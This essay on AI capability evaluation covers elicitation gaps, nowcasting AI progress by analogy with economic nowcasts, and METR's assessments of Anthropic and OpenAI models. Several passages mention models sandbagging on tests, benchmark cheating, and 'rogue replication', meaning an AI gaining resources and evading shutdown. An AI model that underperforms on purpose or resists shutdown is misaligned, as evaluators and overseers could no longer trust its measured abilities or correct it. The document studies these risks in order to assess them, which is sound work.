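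Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as elicitation methods improve. The red team can read the same papers as the attackers, so it should stay ahead of them, and the developer can respond if the model becomes more dangerous. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after they are published, can wait two years for better methods. No red team can match the combined efforts of everyone who might work on an openly available model. For such a model, the developer has to forecast how much elicitation will improve.

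Barnett and Thiergart's objection still holds for claims about what a set of weights could ever do, but Redwood's approach supports the narrower claim that a particular group of people, with the access they have and the methods of a particular period, will not get the model to do a specific thing. A developer often needs only this narrower claim when assessing misuse of a model that stays on secure servers.

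The two sides disagree more about models that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart think no amount of testing within the current approach can reliably assess the risk these models pose. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and expects training to remove some forms of sandbagging quite easily. Results with password-locked models give Redwood's view some support, but only for abilities humans can measure.

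### How large the gap has been

Some of the clearest evidence comes from two teams testing the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, METR got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51. Anthropic later got only 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Someone who saw only Anthropic's figures would have concluded that AI was weak at these tasks and improving slowly.

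Starace cites a similar gap between low and high levels of elicitation for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Google DeepMind found a larger gap when it recalculated its own result on an AI research task to allow for several attempts.

| Model | Test | Weaker elicitation | Stronger elicitation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Exploiting software flaws | 5% | 71% | New scaffold |
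| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | SWE-Bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | More elicitation |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Part of RE-Bench | 0.21 | 0.51 | Different team |
| A Google DeepMind model | AI research task | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | Several attempts instead of one |

People are more likely to write about a large gap than a small one, so these cases probably overstate the typical gap. They still show that a competent organisation can miss more than half of what a model can do on a test. Barnett and Thiergart also cite work in which improvements made after training made models perform as well as much larger ones.

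Whether several attempts should count as elicitation depends on what the score is for. joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that an AI should be allowed to spend tokens until its performance levels off or it costs more than a human doing the same task. On RE-Bench, performance in a single long attempt tends to level off, but a scaffold can get further by running many shorter attempts and keeping the best-scoring one. A user who can compare results this way could do the same, so the higher score is the relevant one for that user.

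The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since studied computing time more systematically. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used the same simple scaffold throughout and five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens. On three of the benchmarks, the published limits allow a direct comparison:

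| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |

When a run exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the experiment, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each version, and added earlier data from two hacking tests with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens.

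Larger token budgets substantially raised scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, a test of command-line work and the hacking tests. Scores on some other benchmarks rose less with extra tokens, but repeated submission improved performance on all five main benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones, making progress look slower than it is.

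Not every user could get all of these gains. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a software benchmark, but a person who doesn't know the answer to an expert question can't give that feedback. In hacking, the model can often get it from the target system. The FrontierMath results come from only 12 tasks, so each task counts for about eight percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, however, and a determined user who adapts the scaffold to the task might do better.

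McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing time instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can do with that method. If it has levelled off, that is some evidence of a limit, though a time limit or poor handling of long texts can produce the same shape. Both ends of the curve are useful because attackers range from poorly funded ones, who can afford only the low budgets, to states.

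### Is the gap shrinking?

A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the gap between what models do and what they could do with better elicitation has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on large numbers of tasks, which should bring out most of what a model can do on tasks of that kind. For messier work, the commenter proposes a rough bound, which is that a model with better elicitation could do as well as it does on the training tasks. This is a sensible working assumption, but a model could have an unusual strength that does not show up on the training tasks.

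Starace predicted before testing that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Results on easier general-assistant tasks partly fit this prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4 for GPT-5.5. On harder tasks, the gap was 6 points for GPT-5.5, but 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 14 for Opus 4.7, and Starace rejected the prediction. He had switched off the models' reasoning modes, however, so the gaps might be different in normal use.

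The two views are compatible if they concern different computing budgets. The commenter's argument covers elicitation that uses about as much computing per task as training did. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with far larger budgets than usual and found that newer models make better use of the extra computing. So the gap may have narrowed for users with ordinary budgets and grown for anyone willing to use a hundred times as much computing.

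Elicitation quality also varies between models in a single comparison. For its time-horizon study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others, as Starace notes. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often work for one model or task but not another. Elicitation affects rankings less than scores. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted considerably but the order of the models stayed stable. Stable rankings help a customer choosing between products, but a developer checking a model against a safety threshold needs an accurate score, because the threshold is an absolute level.

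### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, using AI research as the test case. Its tests were becoming too easy. The model reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold beyond which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still judged that the model was below that level, though possibly approaching it on well-defined tasks, and far from able to automate all of the company's AI research. The main remaining evidence for these judgements was a survey.

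Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff about the chance that, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them put the chance above 50%. Among other weaknesses, the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

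The survey question is partly about elicitable capability, because it concerns an existing model with "modest" scaffolding improvements (the questionnaire's wording). It is also a forecast of what engineers would manage to build within three months. Nobody had built the improved scaffold, so the staff were estimating its effect from their experience with the existing model, some of which was with versions before the final one.

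One of the main objections in METR's review, published in May, was to the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 49% chance had to tick the same box. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced the same result Anthropic reported, even though a 40% chance of such a large change is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

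Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but warned that selective follow-up could push answers towards lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR's original review criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a "no". METR then updated its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the report.

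The wording may also have influenced the staff. The questionnaire opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key table had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about whether people can judge such questions accurately, because of its own trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical of estimates of the most that elicitation could achieve with a model the respondents had not used for long. A larger sample would not solve that problem, because colleagues who work with the same tools may all make the same mistake.

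METR also thought Anthropic's bar was too high. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. Many of the dangers that worry Anthropic would then be present, even though the model had not replaced every researcher. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to use AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

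Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic had privately shared more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough. Evidence from after the model's release persuaded METR. METR had run its own evaluations, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any important field of research.

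By then, the three months in the survey question had roughly passed. Many customers had used the model with their own scaffolds, and they had a strong commercial interest in making it do more. Together they had probably put far more effort into elicitation than Anthropic's testers could, which makes their apparent failure to automate research better evidence of what the model can do than the survey. This evidence is still incomplete, since a company that succeeded might not disclose it, and someone may yet find a better method.

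Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model, but it could have run a direct trial. One engineer could have spent two or three weeks building the best research scaffold possible, about as much work as METR put into tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study. The engineer could then have recorded how much of a junior researcher's work the model completed and whether the results were still improving. Such trials matter even more for a model that a company uses only internally, because no outside customers will test its limits.

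## Estimating the present from late and partial data

People outside an AI company usually learn what its newest models can do months after its staff do, so they have to judge how capable AI is today, or how fast it is improving, from older and incomplete evidence. Economists have the same problem with national output. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends, and central banks often have to make decisions before then. Economists fill the gap with nowcasts, a term that Macrosynergy's *Ten things investors should know about nowcasting* traces to meteorology, where it means a forecast of the weather now and in the next few hours.

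A measurement records what someone observed. A nowcast estimates something that already exists but that nobody has measured yet, and a forecast predicts something that has not happened yet. Economists also use "nowcast" for estimates of the very recent past and the very near future, so the boundary with forecasting is blurred. Missing or misleading data can make either a nowcast or a forecast wrong, but a forecast can also be wrong because something changes after it is made.

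### How a nowcast works

Economic data come out on different dates, so in the middle of a month an economist may have last month's employment figures but only older trade figures. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, call the uneven end of such a dataset a "jagged edge". Their method uses whatever data have arrived and updates the estimate with each new release.

Only the unexpected part of a release moves the estimate. If economists expected 200,000 new jobs and the official figure is 200,000, the nowcast doesn't change, though they can be more confident in it. *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2005) calls the unexpected part "news" and separates the effect of a release's timing from the effect of its content. Surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had a large effect on the paper's nowcasts. An early survey can move an estimate more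 than a better statistic that comes out later, because economists know less when the survey arrives.

Each source gets a weight according to its reliability. Suppose an estimate based on the recent trend puts growth at 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, which means there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure is within one point of the estimate. An estimate based on a new indicator puts growth at 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weight for each source is its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The trend therefore gets a weight of 1 and the indicator a weight of 4.

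Combined estimate = (1 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.0) / (1 + 4) = 1.2

Standard deviation = 1 / √(1 + 4) ≈ 0.45

The indicator is one point below the trend and has four-fifths of the total precision, so the nowcast falls by 0.8 points. If another indicator has a value of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1.0, adding it raises the nowcast to (5 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 6 = 1.3 and lowers its standard deviation to 0.41.

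Combining sources as if their errors were independent makes the result look too certain if they share errors. Suppose two indicators each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.35 if the two errors are independent, but 0.47 if they have a correlation of 0.8, so in that case the second indicator reduces the uncertainty only slightly.

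### GDPNow and its errors

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a live nowcast of US GDP called GDPNow. The model estimates each component of GDP, such as consumer spending, from monthly data, and fills in any missing months with forecasts. For components that are hard to estimate this way, according to slides from a webinar of the economists' association TABE (2021), the model makes a second forecast from past quarterly figures alone and averages the two, with weights that depend on their past accuracy. The forecast from monthly data generally gains weight as more months come in.

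The estimate can change quickly. GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter growth fell from 3.0% on 2 March 2026 to 2.1% on 6 March (investingLive, 2026). New data had lowered the model's estimates of growth in consumer spending, from 2.8% to 1.8%, and in private investment, from 7.9% to 6.8%.

GDPNow has an error record because the government later publishes the figure that the model estimates. From the third quarter of 2011 to the third quarter of 2022, its final estimates missed the government's first estimate by an average of 0.82 percentage points, according to the Atlanta Fed. The root-mean-squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 1.22 points. That is about 1.5 times the average error, while the ratio for normally distributed errors is 1.25, so a few very large misses probably account for much of the total error.

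The pandemic made GDPNow's errors much larger. Its average miss was about 0.5 percentage points in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 points from then until spring 2022 (Atlanta Fed, 2022). Professional forecasters did little better, with their average miss rising from about 0.5 to 1.7 points. In spring 2022, the day before the government reported that the economy had shrunk, GDPNow still showed growth of 0.4%. An error record from a stable period is therefore a poor guide to accuracy during rapid change, when people most want a nowcast.

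### Why Google Flu Trends failed

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected this information from doctors but took a week or two to publish it, while Google could count flu searches almost immediately. Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. In early 2013, its estimates were about double the CDC's figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

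Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. One reason was that Google had chosen the search terms that best matched just 1,152 data points from 50 million candidates, so some matched by chance or because people searched for them every winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which could increase the number of flu searches even if no more people were ill.

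A simple projection from the CDC's figures was more accurate than Google's search-based estimates, even when the CDC figures were weeks old. Combining the two sources worked better still, so the searches did contain useful information. Google erred by relying on searches alone and assuming that their link to illness would stay the same. The link between benchmark scores and ability can similarly weaken once developers train models for the benchmarks.

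### Early and late signs of AI progress

Scores of public models are a lagging indicator of AI research, meaning that they change only after the research has progressed. Researchers have to find an improvement, train a model with it, and test and release the model before anyone outside can measure the effect. Discoveries made with AI may lag even further, because someone has to use the model, check the result and publish it. In August 2026, two researchers at METR looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. No acceleration in such records could mean either that nothing had sped up or that the results had not been published yet.

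Figures from inside a company are more up to date, but they can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what the figure might imply for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The amount of code is a measurement, but the doubling is a nowcast that assumes the relationship between code and useful work has not changed. AI models may write longer code than people do for the same job.

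Public scores also leave out models that a company keeps for its own staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that adding Anthropic's internal models to its public ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. It also makes it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, which one could argue from the public models alone.

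The gap between the best public and internal models depends on the measure. Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index of general capability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz equates this lead to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give it a broad set of general skills. An outsider who knew only the index would have missed Model 2's large lead on the work that matters most for speeding up AI research.

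### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a nowcast of how much faster the company is improving its models, made with far better access than outsiders normally get. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

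The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. AECI includes some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, one year of progress equals about two years at the earlier pace.

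The 95% confidence interval for this figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Across other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. All of them are above 1, so there is better support for some acceleration than for a doubling. The estimate can change a lot depending on where the analyst places the break between the slower and faster periods. In Anthropic's April 2026 figures for Mythos Preview, the speed-up was 1.9 times with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times with the break at Opus 4.6, released only a few months later.

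METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make them a poor comparison for Anthropic.

METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the interviews and internal data, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most but not all of the METR staff involved held this view.

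METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add up, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks some other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025.

METR's reasons for crediting AI with so much of the acceleration are not public. Anthropic could redact any confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outside readers can examine the analysis of the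 index but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was just below twofold, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Both estimates come largely from Anthropic's data and may share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found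 it plausible, based on similar evidence, that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and research improvements, so their growth rates, *c* and *m*, add. For *c* + *m* to double while *c* stays the same, research improvements have to grow at 2*m* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times as fast as before. Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

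Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and that computing power stays fixed, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly confirms it, because METR doubted, when reviewing Anthropic's earlier survey, that people can judge such questions accurately.

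### Which parts are measurements

The assessment contains several kinds of claim.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's benchmark scores | Observed performance | Tests of named models |
| AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Measurement, if one accepts the index | Trend lines through those scores |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Nowcast | The index, interviews and redacted data |
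| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | Nowcast | METR's judgement, with its reasons redacted |
| AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself | Nowcast | METR's judgement from its work at Anthropic |
| No obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year | Projection | Analysis that Anthropic mostly redacted |

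The second and third statements are easy to confuse because their numbers are similar. The second describes scores on an index, while the third covers current work inside the company, including work on models whose training isn't finished.

News reports shortened the finding further. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks. This also changes the comparison, because METR's faster period had already begun by November 2025, a year before the article.

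The Atlanta Fed learns how far off its GDPNow estimate was soon after each quarter ends, but METR will never have an official figure to compare with its estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic. Outsiders can partly check that estimate once they can test the models Anthropic was developing in October, but those tests cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI.

### Does AI progress have a unit?

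We can only say that progress has doubled in speed if we measure it on a scale where each unit represents the same amount of progress. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Rankings lack this property because first place might be just ahead of second, and second far ahead of third. Capability indices may be more like rankings than they appear.

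The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as METR's time horizons:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

If α is 1, raising a score from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does raising it from 73% to 88%. These improvements count as equal because of the curve Epoch chose. Another curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130 on one index, so progress appears to double in speed. Another index could rank them in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, and progress would appear steady.

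Time horizons, which Fithian's results showed to be an uneven unit of capability, have the same problem. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every extra minute were the same amount of progress, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Researchers usually plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, which gives a more sensible picture but is also a choice.

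Changes in the benchmarks add to the problem. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and long reasoning, which are strengths of recent models, and they tend to separate models more sharply than older ones do. Researchers can adjust an index for this, but the adjustment depends on all the benchmarks following the same kind of curve. If they don't, new tests could make steady progress look like it is accelerating. Agreement between two measures would not rule this out, because both may have moved to harder reasoning tasks at about the same time.

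This objection is too serious for METR's 1.9 to be treated as a physical speed, but the figure still has some value. To explain the whole acceleration, the index would have to exaggerate progress by a factor of nearly two above the level that Anthropic's models had reached in October 2025. Other developers' models would then seem to accelerate in the same way once they passed that level. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is some evidence that exaggeration doesn't explain the whole acceleration, though other developers may have reached that level later or progressed more slowly.

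Better evidence would come from quantities that have real units. Researchers can measure, for example, how much less computing power they need today to reach a score that a model reached a year ago. Halving the computing power needed means the same thing at any level of capability, at least for that benchmark. Estimates of algorithmic progress often take this form. METR saw estimates of this progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them.

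Revenue is also measured in equal units. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration may come from a change in the mix of companies. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10 times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

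## What later models will be able to do

The pace of AI progress can change, so even a perfect estimate of the current pace would not be enough to determine what next year's models will be able to do. A projection describes a later state if stated assumptions hold, such as that a trend continues. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, so the forecaster has to allow for the chance that the assumptions fail. Someone who saves £200 a month can project savings of £2,400 after a year, but to forecast the total, they would also have to consider the chance of losing their job.

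### From a projection to a forecast

Turning a projection into a forecast requires two further numbers: the probability that the assumptions fail, and the probability of the outcome if they do. Suppose a company projects that, if the present trend continues, there is a 2.5% chance that its models will exceed some level within six months. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a break in the trend, and that after a break the chance of exceeding the level is 50%. Then

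P(exceed) = 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 2.25% + 5% ≈ 7%.

The forecast is almost three times the projection, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the case that the projection leaves out.

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Cotra projected that if this pace continued, the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's forecast, which also allowed for the possibility that the pace had recently increased, had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

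By early March, Cotra considered this forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At least some of the time, it could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, Faisal reported working-week tasks for GPT-6 Astra. If those mean a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, the horizon is at the upper end of Cotra's original range and well below the revised guess, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

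Developers often put a measurement and a forecast side by side. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the new coding model does not reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. In the next sentence, OpenAI says it expects current trends to continue and other models to cross that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI supports its judgement about the new model with three sets of hacking tests, but gives no date or probability for its forecast.

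### METR's projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a much more precise claim about the same model in November 2025, in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*. It asked whether OpenAI's next six months of development could lead to AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. Either danger could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so a test at release might come too late. METR therefore tried to put an upper limit on the capabilities OpenAI might have by the following spring.

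METR first measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's, released in August, was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR had only ten days between first receiving an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and sending OpenAI a draft on 14 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results so far, and METR relied mainly on results from after that warning.

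METR also checked whether it had badly underestimated the model. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and doing both raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. Each attempt could use 32 million tokens, but the model gained little beyond 5 million.

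To make the projection, METR drew new sets of results at random from its data, as it does when calculating margins of error. From each set, it estimated both the model's current horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's models. Estimating the two together matters because they come from the same tasks. Combining the highest plausible starting level with the highest plausible growth rate would have produced a result more extreme than either.

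Next, METR moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. This adds 60 days of growth to the projection for any given date. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. Finally, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for each future date. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

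A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each choice contributes. If a horizon *h* doubles every *d* days, after *t* days it is *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*). The figures below are for 10 April 2026, 142 days after METR published its result. They use the measured horizon and the top of its interval, with the two doubling times METR considered.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Without the 60-day shift | With the shift |
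|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min | 7 months | 4.3 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 2 h 42 min | 4 months | 6.1 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 5 h 50 min | 7 months | 9.3 hours | 11.3 hours |
| 5 h 50 min | 4 months | 13.1 hours | 18.4 hours |

METR's 13 hours 25 minutes is well above the middle of these figures, as an upper limit should be. METR thought most ways of extending the trend would give a limit below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours in the rest of its argument. It called the exercise both a "forecast" and a "projection". It was a projection, because METR made it conditional on there being no major breakthrough and gave no probability for one.

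### From 20 hours of work to catastrophic risk

A limit on time horizons does not by itself limit danger, so METR next translated the 20-hour limit into failure rates. OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. At 80% reliability, the horizon would be about a quarter as long, so the models would still fail more than one in five day-long tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed every attempt at two such long projects, a stargazing program and a text-based adventure game.

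METR then argued that AI agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a trial in early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, METR had found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source programmers who used AI, even on short tasks.

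Capable assistants alone would not be enough for a tenfold speed-up. METR estimated that in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time originally needed to write it. If people must spend a fraction *r* of the original time on this work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*r*, even if the AI writes the code instantly, so it stays below ten when *r* is above 0.1. METR considered rogue replication even less likely, because the system would have to carry out complex operations reliably while the police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. It concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents in the next six months was very low, provided the trend held.

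The premises of this argument have very different support.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of about 2 h 42 min | Measured by METR |
| The horizons of OpenAI's models had grown fairly steadily | Measured by METR |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's assurance |
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities | OpenAI's assurance |
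| OpenAI's internal models were no more than about 60 days ahead | METR's assumption; OpenAI later shared confidential information |
| There would be no exceptional breakthrough or jump in computing power | Assumed |
| Later agents would also do worse at real work than on benchmarks | Observed in earlier agents, assumed for later ones |
| A horizon below 20 hours is too short for either danger | METR's judgement |

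METR treated OpenAI's assurances as true without verifying them. Some improved the assessment because they concern facts that only the developer could know, but an outside reader cannot check them. The assumption about breakthroughs is the most likely reason a sound projection would lead to a wrong expectation. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out a significant break and that it had been making projections of this kind for only about eight months.

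### What models scored by April 2026

GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public chart on 10 April, was the newest OpenAI model METR had measured by April. In an AI-generated news report, Smith gives its horizon as about 5.7 hours, less than half the projected limit. The figure is between the 4.3 and 6.1 hours that the two doubling times give without the shift. It implies that the horizon has doubled about every four and a half months since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

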